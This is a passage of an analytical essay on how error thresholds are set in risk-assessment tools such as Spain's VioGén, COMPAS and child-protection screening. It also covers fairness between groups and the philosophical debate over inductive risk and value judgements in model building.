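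Flagging only high scores would produce fewer false positives but miss more killings. In the validation sample, a high score flagged 48 percent of the women killed and 9 percent of the others. Flagging medium scores as well would identify about five more of the 13 women killed in 2026, but it would add about 33,000 false positives, or roughly 6,900 for each additional woman identified. It could still be reasonable to make 6,900 phone calls to reach one woman who would otherwise die, especially as the calls may help some of the others. But police could not guard 6,900 women around the clock, and restricting 6,900 men because of the score alone would be indefensible.

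The developers argued that police need a sensitive tool for first screening, while judges should give more weight to specificity because their decisions matter greatly to defendants. However, the "special relevance" note puts a flag set for police screening into the court file. The note includes a request for an expert assessment, which could correct a false alarm if experts are available. Bolaños reported in *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas* (October 2026) that the units that assess victims were overloaded or did not yet exist. Bolaños also quotes a prosecutor who coordinates work on violence against women and considers VioGén 2 a good tool.

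The homicide scale also strongly affects the overall ratings. Baena's figures for August 2026 show the label on 79 percent of medium-risk cases and 96 percent of high-risk ones. Low-risk cases never have it. This is consistent with the homicide scale moving women up from the lowest level, which would mean its cut-offs now affect ordinary police follow-up as well as the most dangerous cases.

The makeup of the developers' sample is another reason to doubt the 84 and 60 percent figures. About 72 percent of the women killed had never reported the man. Professionals filled in the form for them after their deaths, using information from teams that had reviewed the killings. The comparison group consisted entirely of women who had gone to the police. In the resulting data, women who thought the man could kill them were much less likely to be among the dead (odds ratio 0.13). Reported physical violence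 was also associated with a lower likelihood of being killed.

Fear and beatings looked protective in the data, which they surely aren't. Women who go to the police have usually suffered violence or are afraid, and they can say so, but investigators can't ask a murdered woman what she feared. The developers left these two indicators out of the homicide scale and attributed the surprising results partly to unreported cases. But the same problem could make the indicators they kept look more predictive than they are. For example, a team reviewing a murder may discover money problems that an officer taking a report would never hear about. The scale may therefore be worse at telling future killers from other men in reported cases, which are the ones police use it on.

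### What can deaths after low ratings show?

Eticas, an organisation that studies the social effects of technology, offered in 2018 to audit VioGén confidentially and for free, but the interior ministry did not agree. Eticas then carried out an external audit using interviews with survivors and public information, including court data on women who had been killed. It found that 71 of the women murdered by partners or ex-partners between 2003 and 2021 had previously reported abuse. Those with a VioGén record had been rated between "negligible" and "medium", according to the BBC. Gemma Galdon, who founded Eticas, wants to know whether those errors were unavoidable or a better system could have protected the women.

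Juan José López-Ossorio, who led the homicide study and heads the ministry's research on gender violence, dismissed the audit because Eticas had no access to VioGén's data. This is a weak reply, because the ministry had refused to give Eticas that access. He also worries that an external audit could endanger women whose cases are on file or compromise police procedures. That is a serious concern about publishing the data, but Eticas had offered to work confidentially.

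A list of killings alone doesn't show whether the cut-offs are too high. Since almost 84 percent of active cases are rated low, many deaths would follow low ratings even if the scale worked well. Suppose a woman rated high or extreme were 20 times as likely to be killed as one rated low, and a woman rated medium five times as likely. With the number of cases at each level in October 2026, 47 percent of killings would be of women rated low, 43 percent of women rated medium, and only 11 percent of women rated high or extreme. An auditor who looked only at the deaths would conclude that the system had underestimated the risk in almost all of these cases.

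To judge the ratings, an auditor would need to know how often women at each level suffered further violence and what protection they had received. Only the ministry could supply this information. López-Ossorio says there is no doubt that police protection greatly reduces the chance of further violence. He may be right, but comparing women who have protection with women who never reported would not prove it, because the two groups differ in many other ways. Researchers could test it better by comparing women just above VioGén's cut-off for a high rating with women just below it, as Rittenhouse and colleagues did for families in Allegheny.

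Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that nobody has systematically studied how the ratings influence police or courts. The ministry has seldom let academics use the data. López-Ossorio and colleagues concede that researchers outside the system have limited ability to replicate their results.

Better ratings would also have a limited effect on the number of deaths. Of the 47 women killed by 23 November 2026, 34 had not reported the man who killed them, so no threshold could have helped them. Eight women had a restraining order in force when they died. A court had already recognised the danger to them, and the failure was at least partly in how the order was enforced or how much protection it gave.

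### The dispute at the end of 2026

On 9 October 2026 the Madrid regional government asked for an urgent review of VioGén and its algorithms because only about 1 percent of active cases were rated high or extreme risk (López Quiroga, 2026, *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos*). The figure is accurate, but it doesn't show that the cut-offs are wrong, because it doesn't measure how many women rated just below high risk are being attacked. If many are, the top category is too small. A small top category is reasonable if the women in it need very intensive protection and police can identify them.

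The 1 percent figure also describes a single point in time. Isabel Espejo, who heads the National Police unit for such cases in Málaga, told the BBC that VioGén rated nine or ten women a month as at extreme risk. At the end of May 2026, the whole province of Málaga had one active case at that level. Unless the 2025 protocol made extreme ratings much rarer, women seem to leave the top level quickly, and many more are rated at that level over a year than at any one time.

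A more useful question for a review is why regions that share the same system differ so much.

| Active cases, 31 May 2026 | Madrid region | Valencia region | Castellón province (in Valencia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 12,519 | 16,761 | 2,508 |
| Medium | 10.7% | 18.1% | 27.6% |
| High or extreme | 1.1% | 1.7% | 3.0% |

These percentages come from adding up the tables in *Datos estadísticos*. Men in Castellón may be more dangerous, or women there may wait longer before going to the police. Officers there may also interpret the same questions differently, raise the computer's rating more often, or take longer to lower a rating or close a case. If so, two women in the same danger get different protection depending on where they live, even though the cut-offs are identical.

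In November, Spain's Transparency Council gave the ministry ten days to hand over records of technical incidents in both versions of VioGén, according to *Interior se ve obligado a revelar los fallos del sistema* (Sánchez, 2026). Such records can show whether the software broke down, and perhaps whether it left any women without a rating. They are of little use for judging whether its cut-offs are in the right place when it works.

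By 27 November, 50 women had been killed in gender violence in Spain in 2026, two more than in all of 2025 (El Plural, *España sufre 50 mujeres asesinadas por violencia de género*, 2026). On 1 December Fernando Grande-Marlaska, the acting interior minister, announced a new police assessment for VioGén 2 with indicators such as digital harassment and economic control (RTVE, *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"*, 2026). The ministry based the new indicators on dozens of killings and attempted killings. The next government will have to introduce the assessment because Spain held a general election on 29 November (Borraz, *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*, 2026).

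Studying killings can reveal warning signs that the current form misses, but a sign that appears in most killings may be almost as common among the 100,000 other cases. If many men monitor their partners' phones and very few of them kill, a new question about monitoring will mostly add false positives. To check for this, the ministry would also have to test the question on women who were not killed. Any new indicator also changes which women score above the existing cut-offs, so the ministry would have to choose the cut-offs again.

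### Two systems with a stated preference between errors

*Forecasting Domestic Violence* (2016), by Richard Berk, Susan Sorenson and Geoffrey Barnes, is more explicit about how it weighs the two kinds of error. The study used more than 28,000 domestic violence arraignments, the hearings at which an American magistrate decides whether to release a defendant until the next court date. The hearings were held in an unnamed large metropolitan area, usually taken to be Philadelphia. The model forecast whether police would arrest a defendant for domestic violence again within two years, and whether anyone would be injured. Berk and colleagues treated a missed offender as about ten times as bad as a false alarm, so the model classified a defendant as safe only on strong evidence.

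About 20 percent of the people whom magistrates released were arrested again for domestic violence within two years, compared with about 10 percent of those the model classified as safe. Berk and colleagues concluded that magistrates could nearly halve the rearrest rate by releasing only that group. They tested the model on past cases, so it did not affect any magistrate's decisions in the study.

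The harm done by that improvement depends on how many people the magistrates would hold. Berk usually adjusts a model until it makes about ten false alarms for each missed offender. If that ratio held exactly in a simplified version with two outcomes, the figures per 1,000 defendants would be roughly as follows.

| | Arrested again | Not arrested again |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast as safe | 42 | 379 |
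| Forecast as dangerous | 158 | 421 |

Magistrates who followed these forecasts would hold 579 people, 421 of whom would not have been arrested again. A failure rate that counts only the people released excludes those 421.

Ten false alarms for each miss is a ratio of errors, like Blackstone's, not a cost ratio. Someone who thinks a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm should hold everyone whose risk is above 9.1 percent. But the average risk among the people forecast as safe is about 10 percent, so some of them must be above that threshold. The model is therefore more lenient than a cost ratio of ten would require. Officials who agreed to "ten to one" may not have known which ratio they were agreeing to.

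The 9.1 percent threshold for detention could instead be too low. Holding a defendant until trial can prevent an assault next month but not one 20 months later, when the case will usually be over. If detention averts only a small share of the arrests the model predicts, the threshold should be much higher. Still, publishing the ten-to-one preference lets readers make both objections, which they cannot do with VioGén's cut-offs.

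Barnes also helped to build the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) for the police in Durham, in northern England. HART covered offending in general, not only domestic violence. It sorted people in custody into three groups according to whether they were likely to commit a serious offence, a less serious one or none within two years. Officers used the forecast to help decide who could join a rehabilitation programme for people at moderate risk instead of facing prosecution.

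The developers distinguished "cautious" errors, which overstate a person's risk, from "dangerous" ones, which understate it, and built the model to make more of the cautious kind. A cautious error could keep a suspect off the programme, while a dangerous one could expose someone else to a serious crime. In a test on later cases, HART put about 63 percent of people in the right group. That figure is hard to interpret because a model built to favour one kind of error gives up some accuracy. Durham later stopped using HART, citing the resources needed to keep the model up to date and properly supervised. A model built this way needs that upkeep because the balance between the two kinds of error changes as crime and policing change.

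### DASH and DARA in Britain

British police mostly rely on questionnaires and an officer's judgement. The DASH questionnaire, which forces adopted from 2009, consists largely of yes-or-no questions, and officers then grade the risk as standard, medium or high. Police normally refer high-risk cases to the panel of agencies that plans a victim's protection. Under guidance from SafeLives, a charity, 14 "yes" answers are usually enough for a referral, but professionals can refer a case with fewer. Counting answers gives each question the same weight, although a history of strangulation is surely a stronger warning than most of the other signs on the list.

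The grades have performed poorly. In a study of Greater Manchester, Grogger and colleagues found that most high-risk grades were followed by no reported violence. They also compared the grades with a rule that predicted no further violence for anyone. The rule was more accurate, as is often the case when the outcome is rare. But the share of people wrongly treated as safe was about the same under both, so the grades produced false alarms without reducing missed cases. A model based on two years of criminal records did better than one based on the DASH answers, and adding the answers to the records barely improved it.

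The College of Policing, which sets standards for forces in England and Wales, developed DARA as an alternative for the first officers on the scene. Its questions cover how often a partner does certain things, because a "yes" alone may not distinguish one incident from constant control. This should help officers recognise coercive behaviour that leaves no injuries. Officers still set the risk grade themselves, so the threshold may vary between them.

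Both questionnaires were still in use in 2025. That year the safeguarding minister, Jess Phillips, told the BBC that DASH did not work and that the government was reviewing the system. On 19 May 2026 a delegation from the UK Parliament's Women and Equality Committee visited VioGén, according to Spain's Ministry of Interior. If Britain adopted a similar system, its grades would be more consistent, and the threshold would be chosen by the few people who set the cut-offs instead of by thousands of officers.

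## Does equal treatment of groups tell us where the threshold belongs?

The best-known objections to risk scores are about race, as in the audit of Allegheny County's tool. But the distribution of errors across races or neighbourhoods is separate from the division of harm between people an agency wrongly flags and people it wrongly misses, so an agency can treat every group alike and still make far too many errors of one kind.

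Suppose the child protection agency covers two districts, North and South. Each has 1,000 reports and 100 children in danger, and the model works equally well in both. The table includes thresholds A and B and two more extreme ones.

| Threshold | Endangered children missed in each district | Safe families investigated in each district |
|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 90 of 100 | 9 of 900 |
| A | 40 of 100 | 180 of 900 |
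| B | 15 of 100 | 415 of 900 |
| Very lax | 1 of 100 | 810 of 900 |

An auditor would find no gap between the districts at any of these thresholds. Even random selection would pass the audit, because if the agency investigated 30 percent of families at random, it would disturb 30 percent of the safe families and miss 70 percent of the endangered children in both districts.

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) makes a similar point about COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. He asks whether its use would be just if nobody had found a racial gap in its errors. People could still object that the state should not jail anyone for a crime they might commit later. He takes no side on that objection, but comparing races could not settle it.

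### The case for one threshold

The dispute over COMPAS began in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica examined scores from Broward County, Florida, counting 5 or more out of 10 as high-risk. Among defendants who were not arrested again, 44.9 percent of Black defendants and 23.5 percent of white defendants had high-risk scores. Among those who were arrested again, 28 percent of Black defendants and 47.7 percent of white defendants had low scores. The tool's makers replied that the scores were calibrated, since Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to be arrested again.

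Both sides had their figures broadly right. Long explains that a calibrated score will normally produce unequal error rates when two groups have different base rates. He gives the example of guessing from people's strides who is over six feet tall. Even if a given stride implies the same chance of being over six feet for men and women, men have longer strides on average, so a larger share of men under six feet than of women under six feet will be wrongly classed as taller.

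Corbett-Davies and colleagues built a model of pretrial detention in which a judge detains anyone whose risk exceeds c, the cost of detention. They proved that using this threshold for every race does the most good, because any exception would either detain someone whose risk is below c or release someone whose risk is above it. A policymaker who insists on equal detention rates, or equal false positive rates, will almost always need a different threshold for each race, so some white defendants would be jailed at a level of risk at which Black defendants are released.

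A change to the hotline example shows how one threshold produces unequal errors. Suppose the model sorts reports into a lower band, where 5 percent of the children are in danger, and a higher band, where 30 percent are. The agency's threshold is 10 percent in both districts, so it investigates every report in the higher band. Suppose also that South has many more reports in that band than North.

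| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Reports in the higher band, all investigated | 200 | 600 |
| Children in danger | 100 | 200 |
| Needless investigations | 140 | 420 |
| Share of safe families investigated | 16% | 53% |
| Endangered children missed | 40 | 20 |
| Share of endangered children missed | 40% | 10% |

The agency is more than three times as likely to investigate a safe family in South as one in North, even though it treats families with the same score alike.

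Corbett-Davies and colleagues measured the effect using records of 3,377 Broward County defendants and their own risk model. A single threshold that detained 30 percent of defendants would have detained 31 percent of the Black defendants who were not later rearrested for a violent crime, compared with 14 percent of the white ones. Equalising these false positive rates while detaining the same number of people meant releasing some high-risk defendants and detaining lower-risk ones instead. They estimated that this would increase violent crime by released defendants by 7 percent, a harm to victims that neither false positive rate measures.

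This is a strong case for using the same threshold for everyone when errors do the same harm no matter who is being judged, but it doesn't establish what that threshold should be. The proof holds for any value of c between 0 and 1, and the 30 percent figure just matched the share of defendants whom COMPAS rated medium or high risk.

Long goes further and argues that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. He imagines a teacher who marks two classes by the same standard. In one class, 40 percent of the students who deserved an A get a B, and in the other only 10 percent do, because the first class handed in more weak papers. A grade of B is equally likely to be a mistake in either class, so a student in the first would have gained nothing by switching classes. Similarly, a safe South family in the higher band would have faced an investigation in North too.

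That argument holds only if the family would have had the same score in North. If its score is high because officials in South keep fuller records on poor families, moving to North would have lowered the score, and the family has a legitimate complaint about the data. Long agrees that arrest records can be biased in this way, but he would correct the score and accept whatever error rates result. He also shows that equalising false positive rates can backfire. If courts used COMPAS to give money to people at high risk of rearrest, equal false positive rates would require Black defendants to have a higher score than white defendants to qualify.

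A single threshold can also hide discrimination. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. In both races, 20 percent of defendants would reoffend. The official uses detailed records to give Black defendants risk scores of 10, 20 or 40 percent, but ignores them for white defendants and scores them all at 20 percent. Both sets of scores are calibrated, yet a threshold of 30 percent detains the Black defendants scored at 40 percent and no white defendants.

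### Does the ratio of errors show how someone weighed the harms?

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) argues that calibration is about what to believe, while fairness is mostly about how to act. She describes a doctor who recommends rabies shots for a baby after a bat gets into the house. The doctor thinks infection is very unlikely, but untreated rabies is fatal. Hellman therefore looks for signs that someone has weighed the harms of the two kinds of error differently for different groups.

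Hellman's proposed sign is the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. In ProPublica's figures, this ratio is about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white ones. Most people would call it discrimination if juries needed proof beyond a reasonable doubt to convict white defendants but only a preponderance of the evidence to convict Black ones. Hellman argues that a required level of confidence can also be expressed as a ratio between errors, so using a different ratio for each race looks like the same wrong.

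But the two forms are not equivalent. In the second hotline example, the agency uses a threshold of 10 percent in both districts, which implies a cost ratio of nine. Yet Hellman's ratio is about 0.4 in North and 5.3 in South, entirely because South has more high-risk reports. DeKay's objection to inferring a standard of proof from Blackstone's ratio also applies here.

Hellman concedes this, noting that if police arrested the first 100 people they met on the street, a fair court would release far more of them than if police had arrested only people they had strong reasons to suspect. She therefore treats an unequal ratio as grounds for suspicion, not proof of unfairness. The concession is necessary because an agency that forced the ratios to match would have to investigate North families at 30 percent while sparing some South families at the same percentage, which is the double standard in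 her own jury example.

The suspicion is that the data may be wrong, for instance because police arrest Black offenders more often than white offenders who do the same things, or that the data may be accurate but reflect an earlier injustice. Hellman gives the example of a parole board that keeps people who were abused as children in prison longer because the abuse makes them more likely to reoffend. The board's prediction may be correct, but acting on it harms these people again because they were abused.

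Both are good reasons to examine a model closely. But a difference in base rates already raises the same questions, and the ratio mainly adds a rough idea of how many people the answers affect. The families just above an agency's threshold are better evidence of how it weighs the two harms. If one in 10 of these families has a child in danger in North but only one in 20 does in South, the agency accepts about twice as many needless investigations in South for each child in danger, and families there have a real complaint of unequal treatment.

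### Which error should the groups share equally?

A difference in error rates between groups can seem unfair to the people a model scores but beneficial to the people it is meant to protect. Bambauer and Zarsky (2025), in *Fair-Enough AI*, point out that most violent crime in America is between people of the same race. When COMPAS underestimates the risk from white defendants, most of the resulting victims are likely to be white. On ProPublica's figures, the tool protected potential Black victims better against a wrongful release than potential white victims.

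The same reversal occurs in the hotline example. Safe families do much worse in South, but endangered children do much better, because the agency misses 10 percent of them there instead of 40 percent. Nobody can say which district the agency treats worse without first deciding how much each error matters, which the comparison of groups was supposed to help decide.

Hellman deliberately compares only the people a tool scores. She disagrees with Aziz Huq, a law professor, who would count the effects on everyone in a minority group, including victims of crime. Her narrower comparison works fairly well in child protection, because the child at risk belongs to the family being scored. In domestic violence cases, if the model scores the man, the comparison leaves out the woman he may attack.

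### Considered trade-offs and real outcomes

No system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so where the law sets no priority among the definitions, Bambauer and Zarsky would accept almost any trade-off that a developer has made consciously and can justify. They would still condemn flaws that someone could fix without making the system worse in another respect. Using the Allegheny records that raised some families' scores while barely improving accuracy seems to be such a flaw.

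This would improve on thresholds that nobody has explained, but it is a weak test of where a threshold belongs. Conscientious officials could write thoughtful defences of both the very strict threshold and the very lax one in the first table. The standard also lets the people who build a system decide whose losses count for more, as long as they do it carefully.

Their more useful suggestion is to replace the single cut-off with graded responses. ProPublica assumed that every defendant with a score of 5 or more would be treated the same. Bambauer and Zarsky imagine a judge who releases people with scores of 1 to 4, sets bail at 5 or 6, orders electronic monitoring at 7 or 8, and detains people only at 9 or 10. Most of the false positives that ProPublica counted would then avoid jail. In a New York study they cite, the share of people arrested again within two years rose from 28 percent at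 a score of 5 to 64 percent at a score of 10, so a single response to that whole range is crude. But as with the voluntary visits in the hotline example, a milder response to people in the middle gives their potential victims less protection than detention would.

Narayanan doubts that we can learn much from a model's statistics about what happens to people. He cites a study of Kentucky, where white defendants benefited more than Black defendants after judges began to use a risk assessment. Within any one county, release rose by similar amounts for both races. The gap arose because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban ones, which an audit of the scores alone would not have shown.

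The strength of this objection depends on how closely people follow the score. Spanish police have almost always accepted VioGén's rating, so its error rates are probably a good guide to who gets protection. Error rates are a weaker guide when users often overrule the tool.

Narayanan also complains that research on risk models tends to avoid the question of where to put the threshold. One well-known study of bail found that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. The study left the choice between the two to judges and society.

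He prefers the approach of Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people whether they would rather be the victim of a given crime or spend a given time in jail. The answers implied that even a short time in jail is a grave harm, and they concluded that no existing tool could identify people dangerous enough to justify detention. Their survey measures how bad each harm is to the person who suffers it, so unlike a test for racial parity, it provides a figure that could go into the cost formula. It doesn't settle whether it is permissible to harm one person for another's sake.

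### How a gap between groups can change a threshold

Comparing groups can still help the agency improve a threshold. For example, it may find that the scores are miscalibrated in one district, in which case it should correct them.

It can also reveal that errors do more harm in one group. Long suggests that pretrial detention may do more damage to Black defendants and their communities, and that each false positive may do more harm where there are already many. If parents in South stop taking injured children to the doctor because so many neighbours have been investigated, a needless investigation there may be twice as harmful as one in North. A missed case in South is then 4.5 times as harmful as a needless investigation, rather than nine times, and the right threshold rises from 10 to about 18 percent. An agency would need evidence of the extra harm to justify this change, because a gap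 in error rates is not enough. Where the groups are races, Bambauer and Zarsky warn that using race explicitly carries a significant legal risk in America.

Bambauer and Zarsky suggest that officials setting one threshold for everyone may consider how a small shift would affect each group. Suppose 100 families each have a 10 percent chance of having a child in danger, and 80 of them live in South and 20 in North. Raising the threshold just above them would spare 72 safe families in South and 18 in North from investigation, but would miss eight endangered children in South and two in North. If missing an endangered child is nine times as bad as investigating a safe family, the total gain equals the total loss. Officials could then reasonably base the decision on the effect on South, perhaps because families there have already been through many investigations. If it is 20 times as bad, missing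 eight children in South would outweigh sparing 72 of its families.

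## Can the people who build a model leave the value judgment to others?

People who build a risk model can try to report only a number and let others set the threshold for acting on it, as in the bail study that Narayanan criticises. Philosophers of science have argued since the mid-twentieth century about whether people who produce evidence can stay out of the decision in this way. They call the problem inductive risk, which is the chance of being wrong when you accept or reject a hypothesis on inconclusive evidence.

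### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) gives the classic version of the argument. "Qua scientist" means in the role of a scientist, rather than as a parent or a citizen.

1. Scientists, in their role as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts one must therefore judge that the evidence is strong enough.
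4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question.
5. So scientists, in their role as scientists, make value judgements.

Rudner compares the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. We would want much more confidence in the first before accepting it. A developer who gives a child protection agency only a flag, "investigate" or "do not investigate", is in the position Rudner describes, because someone had to decide how much evidence of danger was enough.

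Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, denied the first premise. Suppose tests on a sample give some probability that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. That probability might be high enough for a vet to inoculate a pet monkey but too low for a doctor to inoculate a child. A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis once and for all will be wrong for one of them, and the strictest standard doesn't help, because it is too strict for the monkey. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should report the probability and let the doctor and the vet each weigh the harms of error in their own case.

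Risk scores also have this variety of uses. In the earlier example with support visits, the best thresholds were 5 percent for a visit and 20 percent for an investigation, so a family at 12 percent should get a visit but no investigation. The agency can make both decisions from a calibrated probability, but not from a single flag. It can also change either threshold later without going back to the developer. Jeffrey was right that reporting a calibrated score takes the choice of the final threshold away from the developer.

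Rudner had anticipated the reply and argued that reporting a probability of 12 percent means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 12 percent. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his view and admitted that such difficulties might be fatal to it.

Suppose a developer checks 100 past reports in which the model gave the child a 10 percent chance of being in danger, and finds that 14 of the children were. Even with a perfectly calibrated model, 14 or more would be in danger about one time in eight. Raising the predictions will lead to more investigations of safe families if the excess was just chance, but leaving them alone will lead the agency to miss more children in danger if the excess was real. The developer can leave most of this judgement to others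 by reporting that the true figure probably lies between 9 and 22 percent, but somebody still has to decide whether the model has been tested enough to release.

### Judgements buried in the data

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, gave a more damaging answer to Jeffrey. She argued that scientists also risk errors when they choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results, and that the people who later make public decisions never see those risks.

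Her main example is a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. American regulators relied heavily on its count of liver tumours in female rats. A pathologist re-examined the same slides for the Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and seven more did so in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The three counts differed. The seven pathologists could not agree among themselves and settled each slide by majority vote. Treating every borderline growth as harmless makes dioxin look safer and may lead to limits that are too lax, while treating every one as cancer may impose needless costs on industry.

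Hiding which rats received which dose is the usual protection against bias, but it could not work fully here because the livers from the two higher doses showed visible toxic damage. Those doses also produced most of the borderline cases.

Interpreting the results involved a similar risk. The rats on the lowest dose had no significant excess of cancer, which could mean that the dose was safe or that 50 rats were too few to reveal a small effect. Countries that assumed there was a safe dose set limits about 100 times higher than countries that did not.

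In Douglas's account, values affect only which risk of error to accept when the evidence leaves room for doubt, and wanting something to be true is never evidence for it. Values have no role when the doubt is negligible or a mistake would affect nothing outside the research.

A risk model learns from past cases, and somebody has to label each one. They have to decide whether an unexplained bruise was abuse, or whether a shouting match after a separation was a further incident of domestic violence. If they count doubtful cases as abuse or violence, the predicted probabilities go up. An agency can correct for that by raising its threshold, provided that doubtful cases are equally common in all kinds of family. If they are more common in poor families that social workers already know, the model will also rank those families higher, and changing the threshold won't change the ranking.

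The method for choosing variables also affects which errors a model makes. A developer who keeps a variable only if it passes a strict statistical test will discard some warning signs that are real but rare, and a child whose only warning sign was discarded will get a low score. A looser test will keep some variables that are linked to the outcome only by chance, which raises the scores of some safe families. Allegheny County's developers had to decide how strict to be when they chose their variables.

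### Which choices change who is flagged?

An agency can move its threshold up or down a ranked list of families but cannot reorder the list, so the developer's most important choices are those that affect the order.

The first choice is which outcome to predict, often called the target. Suppose one family has a 20 percent chance of a child's removal and a 2 percent chance of a serious injury, while a second family has chances of 5 and 6 percent. A model trained on removals ranks the first family higher, and a model trained on injuries ranks the second higher. An agency that cares most about injuries but receives a removal score can reach the second family only by also investigating the first.

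Developers also choose a training loss, the total penalty for errors that the computer tries to minimise as it fits the model. In *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, Karaca (2021) describes a bank sorting credit applicants. The developer can penalise accepting a bad customer more heavily than rejecting a good one, or the reverse, and each choice will produce a different model from the same data. Karaca concludes that social values enter while the developer is building the model, before anyone applies it. The argument is strongest for models that, like this one, output only "accept" or "reject".

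When a model outputs probabilities, the damage may be reversible. Suppose the developer penalises a missed child ten times as heavily as a needless investigation. A flexible model with plenty of data will keep the families in roughly the same order but inflate their scores, so that a family with a 9.1 percent chance of danger gets a score of 50 percent. An agency that knows about the penalty can convert the scores back, but one that doesn't may apply its own threshold of 9.1 percent to the inflated scores. It will then count the tenfold penalty twice and investigate families whose real chance of danger is only about 1 percent. A simple model is harder to correct, because it can't fit every kind of family well and the penalties affect which kinds it fits best.

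The developer may also have to choose between finished models. Suppose one model finds 50 endangered children with 100 needless investigations, or 85 with 415. Another finds 40 with 100 needless investigations, or 90 with 415. An agency with few staff would want the first model, and one determined to miss hardly any children would want the second. If the developer delivers only one, the agency can no longer choose between them.

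Karaca treats the choice of a performance measure as purely technical, which seems wrong for at least one measure the paper discusses. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value. In the hotline example it is 0.35 at threshold A and 0.28 at threshold B, so a developer who maximised it would choose A, although anyone with a cost ratio of ten should choose B. Karaca argues more convincingly that, once somebody has chosen the measure and the test data, comparing predictions with outcomes involves no social values. As Karaca notes, this agrees with part of what Jeffrey claimed.

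Score bands can restrict an agency's choice of threshold. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion by pointing to the form in which scientific advisers have to communicate their results. If a screen shows only "low" for under 5 percent, "medium" for 5 to 20 and "high" for anything above, an agency that wants a threshold of 9.1 percent must investigate everyone in the medium band or nobody in it. If the screen also shows the probability, the agency can apply the threshold it wants.

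| Developer's choice | Effect on who is flagged | Can the agency undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome to predict | Changes the ranking | Not without a new model |
| Labels for doubtful past cases | Changes the ranking if some kinds of family have more doubtful cases | Only by relabelling the cases and retraining |
| Penalties for errors in training | Inflates or deflates scores, and may change the ranking | The scores, if it knows the penalties, but not the ranking |
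| Which finished model to deliver | Changes the ranking | Only if it also receives the others |
| Score bands | Limits where the threshold can go | Yes, if it receives the probabilities |
| Colours and wording on the screen | None if the threshold is automatic | Yes |

The last row assumes that the agency acts on the threshold automatically. Where staff have discretion, a red label may lead them to investigate a family they would otherwise have left alone. Allegheny gives each household its highest-scoring child's score, which determines which families the default rule covers, even though it also looks like a matter of display.

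An agency can't undo a choice it doesn't know about. Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, argues that building a system to predict reoffending requires trade-offs that reflect values, and that these trade-offs sometimes have much worse effects on some people than on others. Biddle discusses *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about the use of a proprietary prediction tool in criminal sentencing. A judge can decide how much weight to give a score, but can't tell which trade-offs produced it if the tool's maker keeps its methods secret.

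### The critics

Some philosophers think the argument from inductive risk proves much less than its supporters claim. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, reject its fourth step. They accept that scientists can always be wrong, but deny that social values must therefore determine how much evidence is enough. Passing a statistical test is only one stage in establishing a scientific claim, which researchers then check with other methods. In their view, bringing in social values would make agreement harder to reach, because disputes about evidence tend to resolve over time and disputes about social values may not. They also distinguish deciding what to accept as science from deciding what to do.

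This is a good defence of a toxicologist who is writing for other toxicologists. It is a weaker defence of the developer of a hotline model, who builds the score for one practical decision. The agency has to respond to calls promptly and cannot wait for researchers to agree on what counts as neglect. By the critics' own distinction, choosing to predict removal rather than injury is largely a decision about what to do.

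Dressel (2022), in *Inductive risk*, argues that inductive risk would not force even an ideal scientist to use social values in a way that defeats the ideal of value-free science, but that the scientist sometimes should use them. One danger is that experts end up making other people's decisions. According to Dressel, it is illegitimate for an expert to remove an option someone might want, without their consent, because of the expert's own values. A developer who quietly trains a model on removals because they personally believe removals matter most would fail this test. A developer who did it because no injury records were available would pass, but the model would flag the same families, so the agency needs to know about the choice in both cases.

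In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson makes the more ambitious claim that algorithms are value-laden by their nature. She argues that even a superhuman engineer with no selfish motives could not build a value-free one for use in the real world. Any set of data fits many different conclusions, so a program needs assumptions that go beyond the data, and Johnson argues that the choice of assumptions cannot be kept free of social values. She considers the reply that updating probabilities on a fixed body of evidence might still be value-free. She answers that values may enter even there, and that a program confined to this step would be of very limited use.

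Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in Machine Learning*, considers some of this reasoning hasty, because developers often make choices for reasons that concern only whether the predictions will be correct. For example, a developer may stop training early so that the model doesn't memorise quirks of old records. But Sterkenburg agrees that acting on such reasons inevitably involves other value judgements. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, similarly grant that an earlier critic defeated some versions of the argument, but maintain that research involves trade-offs no formal method can resolve.

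### What the developer owes the agency

The criticisms do not refute a narrower claim. A developer can hand over the threshold but has already made other choices that weigh one error against another, and should disclose the ones that the agency cannot undo. The developer should show the agency how the choice of target changes who is flagged, not just name the target in a technical appendix. If the model flags 240 families when it predicts removals, and 70 of them would be replaced by other families if it predicted injuries, the agency needs to see that figure, preferably before the whole system is built around removals. The developer should also deliver probabilities alongside any bands and disclose the penalties used in training.

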